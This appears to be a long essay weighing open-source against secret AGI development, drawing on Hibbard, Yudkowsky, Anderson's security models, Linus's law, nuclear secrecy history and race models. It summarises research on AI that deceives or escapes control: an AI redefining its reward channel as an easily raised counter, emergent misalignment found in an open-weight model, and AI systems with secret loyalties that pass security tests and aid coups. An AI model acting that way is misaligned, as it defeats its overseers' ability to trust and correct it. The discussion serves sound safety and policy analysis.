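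Still, a proof of this kind would not show that the invariant matched what the designers intended. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with the invariant "maximize reward channel", by which its designers mean a big green button attached to it. The AI might redefine the channel as an internal counter it could easily increase. It would still obey the theorem, and the designers "would have proved something unhelpful". Yudkowsky called the link between human intention and human design "weak, untechnical, and unverifiable". He hoped the AI could help check this link, with perhaps 90% probability instead of near-certainty, but he was still trying to work out how.

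Hibbard's conclusion therefore still stands even though this step fails. A team may be able to prove that its AI will keep a goal, but not that the goal is the right one, and outside readers could help judge that. Someone who has spent years finding loopholes in security protocols may well notice a flaw in the goal's definition that the mathematician who wrote it missed. However, these readers mainly need the definition and the reasoning behind it, which a closed team could publish without releasing the code that makes the AI powerful.

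By 2014 the Institute, now called MIRI, had also stopped presenting proof as a guarantee. It said its staff avoided the phrase "provably Friendly" because nobody can be completely certain that a specification captures everything people care about or that the reasoning contains no errors. It still considered a proof necessary, because it expected an AGI to fail without one and thought an AGI with one might work.

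Michael Wilson, who directed research at a company called Bitphase AI, explained on a mailing list why inspection and testing might be a poor substitute for proof. If an AI rewrites itself repeatedly, the uncertainty about each rewrite compounds. For example, if each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving the AI's goals, the chance that they survive a thousand rewrites is only about 37%. Yudkowsky wanted proofs because their reliability does not decay in this way. If the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Human readers could in principle make up for the lack of a proof by checking each rewrite and correcting mistakes, but only if the AI changed slowly enough for them to keep up.

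### Do closed projects get worse criticism?

Goertzel and Pitt thought that having many readers of the code would make an AGI safer. They cited Linus's law, and wrote that experience with software had shown how hard it is for a closed project to get the same level of criticism as a public one. They argued that outside theorists cannot find specific flaws in a design they cannot see, and that publishing the theory of a Friendly AI is not enough, because designing and building a system that conforms to it is a separate problem. They offered this as a qualitative case for their intuition, and did not claim to have shown rigorously that the open approach was safer.

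The security engineer Ross Anderson reported in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) that a vendor's paid evaluators are often much worse at finding flaws than the hostile outsiders, such as competitors and ambitious research students, who examine the product after its release. In his team's experience, security vendors also preferred to keep quiet about bugs until publicity forced them to act. The team once gave a vendor a grace period before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing over which department was to blame.

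One of his examples supports both sides. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had taken any interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. For those 20 years, obscurity had hidden the flaws from people who would have reported them, and it may also have hidden them from thieves.

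### Attackers read the code too

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson asked whether access to source code helps people who want to fix flaws more than people who want to exploit them. He concluded that, under ideal conditions, it helps both equally.

Suppose that each test by someone with the source code has a probability *pᵢ* of revealing bug number *i*, and that the developers fix every bug as soon as a tester finds it. After *t* tests, the bug is still there with probability of about $e^{-p_i t}$. The probability that the next test reveals a bug is then roughly the sum over all the bugs:

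$$E(t) = \sum_i p_i e^{-p_i t}$$

(Anderson's main text omits the factor *pᵢ* in front of the exponential, but his appendix includes the equivalent term.) For a given *t*, a bug contributes most to this sum if *pᵢ* = 1/*t*, because easier bugs have probably been removed already and harder ones rarely show up. Each bug can contribute at most 1/(*et*), where *e* ≈ 2.718, so *N* bugs can contribute at most *N*/(*et*) in total. Anderson showed that in a large program the sum should stay close to *K*/*t* over a wide range, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Halving the failure rate therefore takes as much further testing as the program has already had.

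Suppose that every bug is λ times harder to find without the source code. If testers have the source and attackers do not, an attacker's chance of success at each attempt falls to *K*/(λ*t*). But if the testers also lack the source, their *t* tests find only as many bugs as *t*/λ tests with it, so more bugs remain. The attacker's chance is then (1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*, the same as when both sides have the source.

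| Testers | Attackers | Attacker's chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| have the source | have the source | *K*/*t* |
| lack the source | lack the source | *K*/*t* |
| have the source | lack the source | *K*/(λ*t*) |

A closed company's employees can read its code and outsiders cannot, which seems to put the company in the bottom row. Anderson answered that a large product might have dozens of employees testing it but tens of thousands of outsiders using the trial version. Even if λ were 100, the outsiders' work would soon outweigh the employees'. This answer depends on inside testing being scarce. A company that can run huge numbers of AI testers on its own secret code could come much closer to the bottom row.

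The tie also depends on the program having many bugs, which are independent of each other, which people find at random and which developers fix at once. In his 2005 version, Anderson listed many ways in which real software departs from this:

- Developers may be slow to fix bugs. IBM, according to one study, fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them.
- Bugs may be related, so that the first attack shows people where to look for others, as it did with the bank processors.
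- Programmers may write better code if they know that strangers will read it, which lowers *K*.
- Volunteers tend to fix what irritates them. An enemy government might study a dull part of Linux, such as the software for smartcard readers, much more closely than they do.

A more basic difference for an AGI is that Anderson was counting attackers' successes, while Hibbard's inspection argument is about mistakes that need no attacker. A flaw in an AGI's goals can do damage even if nobody reads its code. Extra readers can then only help to find the flaw, at least until one of them copies the code and runs it, so openness has the advantage for this kind of error.

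Finding such errors by testing could still take far too long. Anderson wrote that engineers have known for decades that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing if it is to run for 100,000 hours on average between failures. By this rule, an AGI that is to fail disastrously no more than once a century on average would need about 440 working years of testing. Reducing the risk to one in ten thousand per century would take more than four million. The rule is crude, and clever readers do not search at random, but it gives a sense of why Yudkowsky wanted proof and why adding a few hundred volunteers would not have reassured him.

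Rare bugs make this worse. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours on average, so that one of them appears about every thousand hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find only about a thousand of them, and will probably miss the one that matters.

### What happened to Linus's law in practice?

The evidence on the law since Raymond's essay is mixed. Anderson cites a study by Eric Rescorla, who examined databases of security flaws and found that discovering flaws reduced the number remaining very slowly, if at all. One would expect this result if flaws are numerous and mostly hard to find, but not if a large readership made every bug easy to find.

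Anderson also roughly compared Windows and Linux, each of which had about fifty reported security flaws a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so by his model it had had more testing and should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable, which it clearly was not. He guessed that Linux matched it through better code or more effective testing. The comparison favours openness, though the number of users is a poor measure of the amount of testing.

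Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Linus's law more directly in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*. They used change records from the kernel, or core, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 to work out who had worked on each file and with whom, then compared these patterns with the kernel's known security flaws. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a flaw than files changed by fewer. Files changed by otherwise separate groups of developers were also more likely to have one, which Meneely and Williams took as support for the law.

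The factor of 16 is only a correlation. Developers probably change large and important files more often, and security researchers probably examine them more closely. The study also counted people who changed the code, while Linus's law is mainly about people who read it and report what they find. An AGI project could let everyone read its code and only a few people change the official version. If the finding reflects a real danger, it is a reason to limit contributions, as Yudkowsky wanted to do in 2001, but not to keep the code secret.

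A flaw also has to be repaired once someone finds it. Anderson wrote that vendors put off fixes because testing them and shipping them to millions of customers costs money, and that customers put off installing them because an update may stop a critical system from working. At the time, most network attacks used flaws that were already public and had a fix. Linus's law barely addresses who does the repairs. An open AGI project with a million readers and five maintainers could accumulate many publicly known flaws that it had not fixed.

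### A fault found too late

Even a quick repair might come too late. Programmers can fix a flaw in a mail program by releasing a new version, but after a hard takeoff it might be impossible to install a corrected version of an AGI.

This objection is stronger against Raymond's way of working than against publication itself. In the bazaar style, users discover many of the bugs by running early versions. With a seed AI that might take off, they would have to find the worst bugs by reading the code before anyone ran it. Much of the appeal of Linus's law comes from projects where people could both read and run the code. But reading works best when there is something definite to read. Commenting on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things.

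Hibbard replied that there would be plenty of time. He thought people would live with household robots and talking computers long before any machine reached the human level. He expected a further delay after that because a brain needs time to learn intelligent behaviour by interacting with the world.

This reply creates a difficulty for his own argument. If an AI learns its behaviour from the world, the code its programmers publish will not contain that behaviour. Readers would most want to inspect what the machine will have learned after ten years, but they could see only how it learns.

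### Open weights

This difficulty is clear in present-day AI models. Programmers write fairly short programs to define and train the network, but the model's abilities and habits come from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download these numbers, though they may withhold the training data and code. A reader can look at every number and still not know whether the model will lie.

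Researchers can, however, do experiments on the weights. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, studied an effect in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. They produced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found a pattern in its internal activity associated with the bad behaviour. Removing this pattern also suppressed bad behaviour in versions of the model trained on different data. The well-behaved and badly behaved versions run on essentially the same program, so nobody could have told them apart by reading it. Outsiders could not have done this experiment on a model they could only question through a company's website.

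The experiment fits a modest version of Hibbard's argument, in which outsiders find a particular fault and test a repair for it. The researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for, so this was far from a full inspection.

Legg's theorem suggests that a full inspection may always be difficult, even for a company's own staff, because a sufficiently powerful predictor has to be too complex for a short description. More readers can still divide the work, and some will try things the staff would not think of. If developers released the training data and intermediate versions along with the weights, readers could also trace bad behavior back to the examples that caused it.

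## Who would hold power over an AGI built in secret or in the open?

Extra readers can help a team that wants a safe AGI and has made a mistake. It is less clear that they can do anything about a team that wants money or power and builds exactly the AGI it intended. Hibbard feared such a team too, which is why much of his case for openness is about politics.

### The builders as everyone's agents

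In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard began with the division of labour. Modern societies rely on experts, and many experts act as agents who make decisions for other people, as legislators do for voters and executives do for shareholders. Any agent may become corrupt and serve himself at the expense of those he represents. Transparency is an essential protection because it lets the people represented find out what the agent decides and in what circumstances.

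Hibbard then argued that the designers of an AGI, and the leaders who control its funding, represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not", because the results will affect everyone more profoundly than any earlier technology. Current law and public opinion do not treat them as humanity's agents, so they may feel no duty to anyone. Even those who accept the duty will face intense temptation because the stakes are so high. He concluded that the law should recognise them as agents and that preventing corruption would then require transparency, including an open-source design.

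Most of this is persuasive whatever one thinks of open source, but the last step is weaker. A voter who suspects a minister of corruption wants to know about meetings, contracts and bank accounts. Similarly, people would want to know who pays for an AGI project and what the team uses it for in private, which they could not learn from published code. The team could even run a different version from the published one. Hibbard wrote that transparency "includes" an open design, so he presumably wanted more than code, but he did not say what.

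Hibbard offered some evidence, which he called anecdotal, that openness improves people's behaviour. None of the fears he had before releasing Vis5D, his program for visualising scientific data, came true. The mailing lists for its users and developers had some foolishness but never a flame war, while a proprietary system in his university department was surrounded by mistrust and technical problems. This is a poor test of his argument that temptation grows with the stakes, because nobody could gain much by betraying Vis5D's users.

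### A quarrel about politics

Hibbard had been arguing with the Singularity Institute about power since May 2003, when he posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) to two mailing lists. In it, he objected to a passage in *Creating Friendly AI* where Yudkowsky expected any regulations from Congress to be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky relied instead on the most advanced projects attracting the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right.

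Hibbard thought that corporations and governments would choose the values of the most powerful AIs, because they would own the five-billion-dollar computers needed to run them. The values they chose would be profit or military power. A researcher's ideas would reach these owners anyway, because the researcher would publish them, sell them or work for hire, or a government would seize them.

In this account, publication is one way good ideas reach powerful organisations, but free code does not give anyone else a five-billion-dollar computer. Hibbard therefore proposed a strong public movement and a government agency to monitor AI development in 2003, and later added a call for open source.

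Yudkowsky replied the next day that "there is nothing to fight over". He said that neither women nor black people could vote in the United States at the start of the twentieth century, and that later generations would almost certainly find the present barbaric too. He concluded that no civilisation should fix its own morality on the future. If the builders instead gave the AI the human capacity for moral improvement, by a method that represented the whole species, nobody would have anything to gain from controlling the project. He thought a working design would be very hard to find, but that finding a fair method for one would be reasonably easy. Anyone fighting over the AI's values was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", he argued, because people who tried to build an AI for profit or conquest would not understand enough to succeed and would destroy the world by accident.

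This reply leaves a gap, because someone who can give an AI any set of values can give it unfair ones. Yudkowsky relied on the builder's character, saying he found it hard to believe that anyone capable of mastering the art would use it for "something so small and mean". But many brilliant scientists have worked for terrible governments, and, as Hibbard had just said, the person who understands the machine in a large project is often not the person who owns it. Hibbard answered that AIs built to maximise profits might empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and that the essential algorithms would not stay secret from powerful organisations.

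Goertzel joined in and attributed the disagreement mainly to the expected speed of takeoff, which explains a lot of it. Yudkowsky had written that he was not worried about the kind of AI that had large social effects and belonged to powerful organisations but could not improve itself rapidly. If such programs raised questions on which voters disagreed, he might dismiss the matter as ordinary politics, but Hibbard was worried about that kind of politics.

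On 26 May, Yudkowsky asked Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds of a good outcome. He said no advocate of regulation had yet managed to do so. Hibbard tried three days later, warning that professionals would have to refine his answer. He proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, must have human happiness as its only initial goal. Software trained by experts in human behaviour would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language.

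Hibbard described two ways to enforce this. Under the stricter one, only a government project could build such machines, with several designs competing inside it. Under the looser one, private projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors in their design teams. In both, the National Academies would oversee a review of every design, but nobody would have to publish code. For the strict version he also suggested police informers, an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and chips that would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate.

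Parts of Hibbard's draft law have aged badly. A single AI chip can now exceed its speed limit. More seriously, by June 2006 Hibbard was telling Yudkowsky that he repudiated the fixed recogniser of human emotions that he had proposed in 2001 and later written into the draft. He now wanted the AI to keep learning what makes people happy. If Congress had passed the law in 2003, it would have required a design that Hibbard himself no longer recommended. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a section of standard mathematics. If both sides can be this wrong about the design, it seems more important that somebody outside the project can make the builders change course than that either side writes the first version.

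Hibbard also accused the Institute of contempt for ordinary people, and compared it to the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s. As evidence, he cited a message in which Yudkowsky wrote that democracy "has known bugs" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. He also cited Samantha Atkins, another participant, who did not want to trust a public that mostly believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. These remarks are scornful, but someone can doubt that Congress would write a good AI law and still not want to rule in its place.

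The better criticism was practical. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how its design would be enforced except by governments. He repeated the point in *Open Source AI*, where he also found it hard to understand why people who scorned public opinion put so much effort into public conferences.

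*The Plan to Singularity* let the superhuman mind itself decide what to do next. The team that built the mind would not rule, but nobody outside the team would have agreed to the arrangement.

### Promising not to rule

A year after the quarrel, Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer to the question of whose values the AI would serve. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of the AI's objective. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, rather than on its programmers' opinions. He later wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the good guys do not build an AI that values whatever its programmers think is a good idea, whether that is libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. He called this "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he says about Friendly AI.

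It would therefore be unfair to say that the Institute planned to impose its own politics. However, a good objective does not determine who controls the AI while it is being taught. In his 2003 reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that a young Friendly AI should not meddle in the real world at all. If it had to, it might as well do what the programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own, because Yudkowsky would trust a programmer more than an infant AI. This is sensible engineering, but it means the programmers would command the AI for some time before it began to serve humanity's wishes. Hibbard had already complained that this left wealthy organisations free to choose the early values.

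Outsiders could read a closed team's published objective and judge whether it was fair, but they could not tell whether the program had that objective, whether the team kept another copy with a different one, or whether the programmers would give up command when they said they would. Publishing the code would help with the first of these problems but do little about the other two. Inspectors inside the project, as in Hibbard's licensing scheme, could look into all three without making the code public. They would need technical skill and independence from the team, and, like the programmers, they would face temptations of their own.

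Goertzel and Pitt were sceptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They argued that a closed group might lose control of its AGI to somebody malevolent if someone subverted its leaders, an outside party used brute force, or a member defected for power, for reward or because of a quarrel within the group. They wrote that history is full of such cases, and that no group's confidence in its own immunity should be taken very seriously.

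They named none of the cases, so the list shows what could go wrong but not how often it does. Openness helps with some of these dangers more than others. A member who defects from an open project cannot sell the code, because everybody already has it. If somebody subverts the leaders, the other developers can take a copy and carry on without them, which the staff of a closed project have no legal right to do. But a government willing to use force can still seize the computers and the people. Publishing the code also gives it to people who would otherwise have had to steal it.

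### Would a fork protect anyone?

In December 2010, the comments on the LessWrong post *Best career models for doing research?* turned into an argument about whether open source would keep AI developers honest. One supporter of open source thought it would distribute power more evenly, mainly because the worst abuses in the software industry seemed to come from companies with proprietary programs. If an open project's developers behave unethically, other people can fork it and make an ethical version, whereas the customers of a closed project often have to accept whatever they are given.

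A critic objected that the supporter had cause and effect backwards, and that open-source developers are less abusive because organisations that intend to abuse people do not publish their code. The critic also argued that a fork protects people who need good software for their own use, but not people harmed by software that somebody else is running. On this argument, copying the code of an unethical AI that was already running would not save humanity.

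The supporter answered the first objection by saying that forking is a real mechanism, whatever sort of organisation tends to choose open source. He cited LibreOffice, a set of office programs. Its developers had recently left OpenOffice with a copy of the code because they feared that Oracle, OpenOffice's new custodian, would mistreat the users.

Both of them were partly right. Open-source projects probably owe some of their good record to the kind of people who start them, so that record makes a licence look more protective than it is. But LibreOffice is a better example than the supporter made it sound. Sun Microsystems had published the code years before Oracle bought the company and acquired the project. An open licence can therefore restrain an owner who would never have granted it, provided that an earlier owner did. This helps protect against one of the failures on Goertzel and Pitt's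 list, in which a project begins with good leaders and later has bad ones.

The supporter answered the other objection by arguing that good software is a kind of defence. People with their own AI can anticipate an attacker's moves and prepare against them, he argued, while people facing a secret AI on somebody else's server are "probably pretty screwed". This may be true if AIs improve slowly and the defenders have comparable computers. In a hard takeoff, the defenders would have to start their copy before the attacker's AI was too far ahead to catch, and even in a slow one they might have the same code as a large company but a thousandth of its hardware. The critic's point therefore still applies, because a fork lets users leave a project, but people can be at the mercy of an AI they don't use.

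The critic also estimated how likely openness was to keep any one party from pulling far ahead. He thought four things would have to be true, and gave each a probability:

| Condition | Critic's probability |
|---|---|
| AGIs never reach a point of explosive self-improvement | 0.4 |
| Everyone has to share code, so that no bad organisation can add secret refinements to the open version | 0.2 |
| Competing AIs remain in a stable balance of power throughout | 0.05 |
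| Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable | 0.5 |

If the four were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500. They are not independent, since a stable balance is much more likely without an explosion, so the true figure on his assumptions would be higher. The supporter disagreed with most of the analysis, but he fully expected some organisations to keep their code secret and thought the critic had underestimated the chance of this, a correction that strengthens the critic's case.

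The supporter's better reply was that he did not assume a permanent balance. He expected a race whether or not the participants shared code, and thought one team might well win it. He wanted the best possible conditions beforehand, and did not think they included trusting a secretive team. On this view, openness could be worth having even if it only made a corrupt winner somewhat less likely. The four conditions tested whether openness could prevent a dominant winner altogether, which is a lot to expect of any policy.

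In another discussion on the site, the sceptical side argued that if only well-meaning groups publish, the others can use all the shared work and keep their own work secret. The other side replied that sharing means giving something up, which makes it a credible sign of good intentions. Groups that share can therefore recognise each other and work together, while those that keep secrets get no help. Losing that help might matter a good deal to a small group that needs volunteers, but less to a rich company that can hire people.

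### Recent work on concentrated power

Some people still defend open source with arguments about power. In *"I support it only if it's open source" should be a more common viewpoint*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, separated two complaints about new technology. One is that it strengthens those who are already powerful, for example because only the rich can afford it. The other is that manufacturers use it against their customers, through data collection, hidden side effects or products that are hard to leave. Buterin noted that newer technologies make it easier to give people something without the rights to it or full information about it. Open code directly addresses the complaint about manufacturers, but it does less about inequality when using the code requires a data centre.

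Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, called the ability to fork "a civic instrument" in *Software Freedom as Civic Care*. Tang compared it to the way scholars' marginal notes in the books of Oxford's Bodleian Library turn into new editions and new schools of commentary. The comparison works well for a public service that citizens want to inspect and improve, but a fork, like a new edition, does not stop anyone from using the original.

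Hibbard's greatest worry, that a small group would use AI to take control over everyone else, now has its own research literature. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. In the past, anyone attempting a coup has needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A leader might replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project might build systems that pass every security test but have a secret loyalty they act on later. Or a few officials might keep exclusive access to an AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

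These scenarios require an AI that reliably obeys its owner, and in 2003 Yudkowsky did not think a selfish builder could make one. They look more realistic now that companies sell AI systems that mostly follow instructions, but a much more intelligent system might not obey anyone.

Davidson and his colleagues recommended that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several separate parties. They wanted governments to oversee the projects more closely and to buy the AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. None of these measures requires a project to publish its code. The measures are closer to the licensed projects and resident inspectors that Hibbard proposed in 2003 than to the open design he asked for in 2008.

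Auditors would still need much more access than a closed team usually gives outsiders. A secret loyalty would probably be in the model's weights rather than its code, so auditors would have to experiment on the model itself and then verify that it was the one the project used.

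## Would openness help careless or malicious builders?

Publishing an AGI gives it to everybody, whereas inspectors can examine it without releasing it. Some of the people who got it would want to do harm, and others would mean well but switch it on before it was safe. Malicious builders need an AI that obeys them, so they at least have a reason to keep it under control. Careless builders could cause a disaster without meaning to.

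People on LessWrong disagreed about whether accidents or deliberate uses of AI were the greater danger. One commenter feared well-meaning builders who make mistakes more than villains, because villains might only want to rule the Earth for a while, whereas the well-meaning builders hoped to set an AI's goals permanently. A supporter of open source thought individuals were probably at greater risk from an AI that worked properly for somebody else than from an accident.

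### Malicious builders

Hibbard admitted in *Open Source AI* that an open design might let malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs. He answered that benign and competent people should outcompete them, and that the resulting "good guy" AIs would then work to prevent "bad guy" ones. He thought this was feasible because AI would very likely appear first in a liberal democracy, and democratic governments control far more technology than any other institution. Because he expected years of warning, he thought these governments would win the race even if everybody could read the design.

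The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a point in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that supports Hibbard. If everyone has the same algorithms, rivals differ mainly in their computers and data, and governments and large companies have much more of both than a terrorist group does.

But Bostrom also described a case in which openness helps small groups. Suppose computers are already fast enough for AGI and only one idea is missing. If nobody shares, each team has to discover everything for itself, so a team twice as large has more than twice the chance of finishing first. If everybody shares, the winner is whoever adds the last idea, and a team's chance is roughly proportional to its size, so a small malicious group would have a better chance than under secrecy. The leading systems of the 2020s have needed enormous amounts of computing power to train, which supports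 Hibbard's position, although running a finished model takes much less.

Hibbard also assumed that good AIs could stop bad ones. That depends on whether defence is easier than attack, and Bostrom imagined a microorganism that would be cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. In that case, being ahead would not be enough for the benign builders. Bostrom added that AIs copied from one open design might all share the same flaw, so the good AIs could fail together.

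Goertzel and Pitt based their answer on experience, noting that many terrorist groups exist but make little use of the open knowledge about many very dangerous technologies. They thought the reason was mainly sociological, since people who join such groups tend not to be the ones who can turn published science into working systems. They admitted that nobody could estimate the size of this effect from first principles, or say with confidence how safe the world was even then.

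Their observation is about knowledge that somebody still has to turn into a device, whereas a finished open-source AGI would already be the device. A group that could never write an AGI might manage to download one and change its goals, and the AGI could then supply the engineering skill the group lacked. Goertzel and Pitt's argument is therefore more reassuring about the early years of an open project, when only experts can do much with the code, than about the period once the AGI is finished.

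Secrecy also has practical limits. One supporter of open source on LessWrong estimated that prediction from past data made up about 80% of the technical problem of machine intelligence. The supporter argued that keeping predictive software secret was a fantasy, because every mobile device would soon use it to complete typing and compress files. It would be more useful, in this view, to limit the damage that bad people could do with it. The supporter forecast the importance of prediction well, since today's language models learn largely by predicting text. But people who know the principle still need the computers to apply it on the same scale.

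### The comparison with nuclear secrets

Hibbard agreed that humanity had arguably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons, but did not think the same reasoning applied to AI. He argued that those weapons can only kill and harm, so an elite that used them would destroy productive capacity and lose its legitimacy, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would lose no production and would become more powerful. He also thought that the owners of an AI could use it to prevent others from developing one, which is much less true of a bomb.

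These are good reasons not to trust the people who hold the secret, but they don't show that sharing it with everybody else would be safe. A technology that can make its owner rich will attract more builders than one that can only kill. And if the first AI can block later ones, it is even more important that a malicious group doesn't build the first one.

Writers on LessWrong were particularly interested in the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear weapons and tried to keep the relevant physics from Germany. The post *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* says that Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. Two years later, worried that Nazi scientists would find the patent, he asked the British Patent Office to withdraw it and secretly reassign it to the Royal Navy. The post also describes how Leonardo da Vinci refused to publish his plans for submarines and how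 Robert Boyle concealed his work on poisons and explosives even from his closest friends. So many readers took the post as an argument for secrecy that its author added a paragraph saying it did not recommend any particular approach.

Others used Szilard to defend the Singularity Institute's tone. When a critic accused the institute of insinuating without evidence that its competitors would destroy the world, a defender replied that this was no more mudslinging than Szilard's warning that chain reactions had huge destructive potential.

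MIRI later commissioned Katja Grace to check the story. Her 72-page study, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), found that Szilard's secrecy had mixed results. It is unclear whether he meant the patent to hide the chain reaction or to bring it to the military's attention, and it did neither. He had more success in persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results from journals. This effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons released in fission. The paper led several powers to start weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilard had probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may not have mattered much, because the Germans ended up far behind for unrelated reasons.

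An experiment on graphite gives the best evidence that withholding a result can work. Szilard's planned reactor needed a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. Enrico Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it low enough for graphite to be usable. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but another colleague agreed with Szilard and Fermi gave way. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe then measured a value more than twice as high, probably because his graphite was impure, and the Germans gave up on graphite. Researchers in Britain made a similar mistake but corrected it because they had access to Fermi's figure. Secrecy worked in this case because it prevented the kind of error correction that Hibbard wanted openness to provide.

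Secrecy also had drawbacks. In June 1940 two Soviet physicists reported in an American journal that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. The lack of any American response helped convince their colleagues that the United States had a large secret project. One LessWrong commenter wrote that Szilard's early secrecy had made it hard for him to find help, and so had arguably slowed down everyone, not just the Germans.

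The Joliot-Curie episode suggests that it would be hard to keep a whole field quiet about AGI. One refusal was enough to end the agreement among nuclear physicists, even though their field was small. A single team can more easily withhold its own code, since it doesn't have to persuade anyone else.

### Careless builders and the length of a lead

Suppose a careful team is *L* months ahead of its fastest careless rival but needs *S* extra months to make its AGI safe. The careful team finishes first only if *L* is greater than *S*.

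Bostrom gives an example value for *S*. Perhaps a team can design and test some of the controls only once the rest of the AI works, and this takes six months. With a nine-month lead, the team finishes three months before its rival. If it has published its code all along, the rival may need only a month to get the code running, and will finish five months before the careful team.

Publication could also shorten *S*, because outside readers may find mistakes sooner. But in this example, their help would have to shorten the safety work from six months to less than one month to make up for the lost lead.

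Secrecy does not always help either. If the careful team is only two months ahead, it loses whether its code is open or closed. If it is behind, as Fox and Sotala feared the Singularity Institute would be, it benefits from its rivals' openness. In both cases its best option may be to persuade the others to take some precautions, which it can hardly do without publishing its safety research.

Openness can also increase the number of rivals. Bostrom argued that a large enough pool of capable teams would probably include at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each team independently has a 5% chance of being that reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is about 14% with three teams and 92% with fifty.

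*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) lists conditions under which a very large number of people might be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. For example, safe AGI would have to be considerably harder to build, and progress would have to depend more on software than on computing power. The list includes the possibility that organisations are bad at keeping software secret, so a team might lose its lead without choosing to publish.

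The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *Should AI Be Open*, the essay about Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, in December 2015, just after OpenAI was founded. In his story, Dr. Amoral would win any fair race because it takes less time to build an AI without testing it. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair because the smartest researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good. The Singularity Institute relied on a similar hope in a 2001 passage that Hibbard attacked two years later. The better researchers were supposed to provide the lead, *L*, and Alexander objected that publishing their results would eliminate it. He described the risk of openness as "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed" of AI research.

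Alexander was much less worried about malice. An interviewer had asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether their plan to share its work would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered, almost as Hibbard had, that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander replied that it would be more than we have any right to expect if anybody had usable control over the first superintelligence.

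In his version of the nuclear comparison, some well-meaning people in 1920 fear that one nation will monopolise atomic bombs made from uranium. They invent a bomb that anybody can build from the parts of a Model T car, but that will blow up the entire hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. They send the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

Hibbard's objections to the nuclear comparison do not apply to this version, which does not require anyone to want a war. But this version assumes that an amateur's mistake would destroy everything, which is disputed. Alexander agreed that openness makes the most sense if AI advances slowly and remains easy to control. His case against openness depended on a hard takeoff and a difficult control problem, much as Sutskever's did in his 2016 email.

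### Could sharing create a careful majority?

Some supporters of openness thought that groups sharing their work would help each other enough to put careful builders ahead. Selfish groups could still take the published code, but one supporter thought this would in no way make up for the lack of technical help. To get that help, they would have to pretend to be good people, and others might realize they were pretending.

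This argument underestimates how much the selfish groups can copy. If the cooperating teams publish everything as they go, an outsider can keep building on their latest work. However fast the teams work, they keep a lead only in things the outsider cannot copy, such as computers, practical know-how and each other's advice. They could keep both their speed and their lead by sharing their work only with one another, but they would then be running a larger closed project.

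Sharing may do more to change what rivals want, and a careful team does not need a long lead if its rivals are careful too. Bostrom suggested that developers would have less reason to put speed before safety if they expected to benefit fully from AI even when somebody else built it first.

### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much risk rival teams would take in a race where the first AI decides everything. Their model has these parts:

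- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
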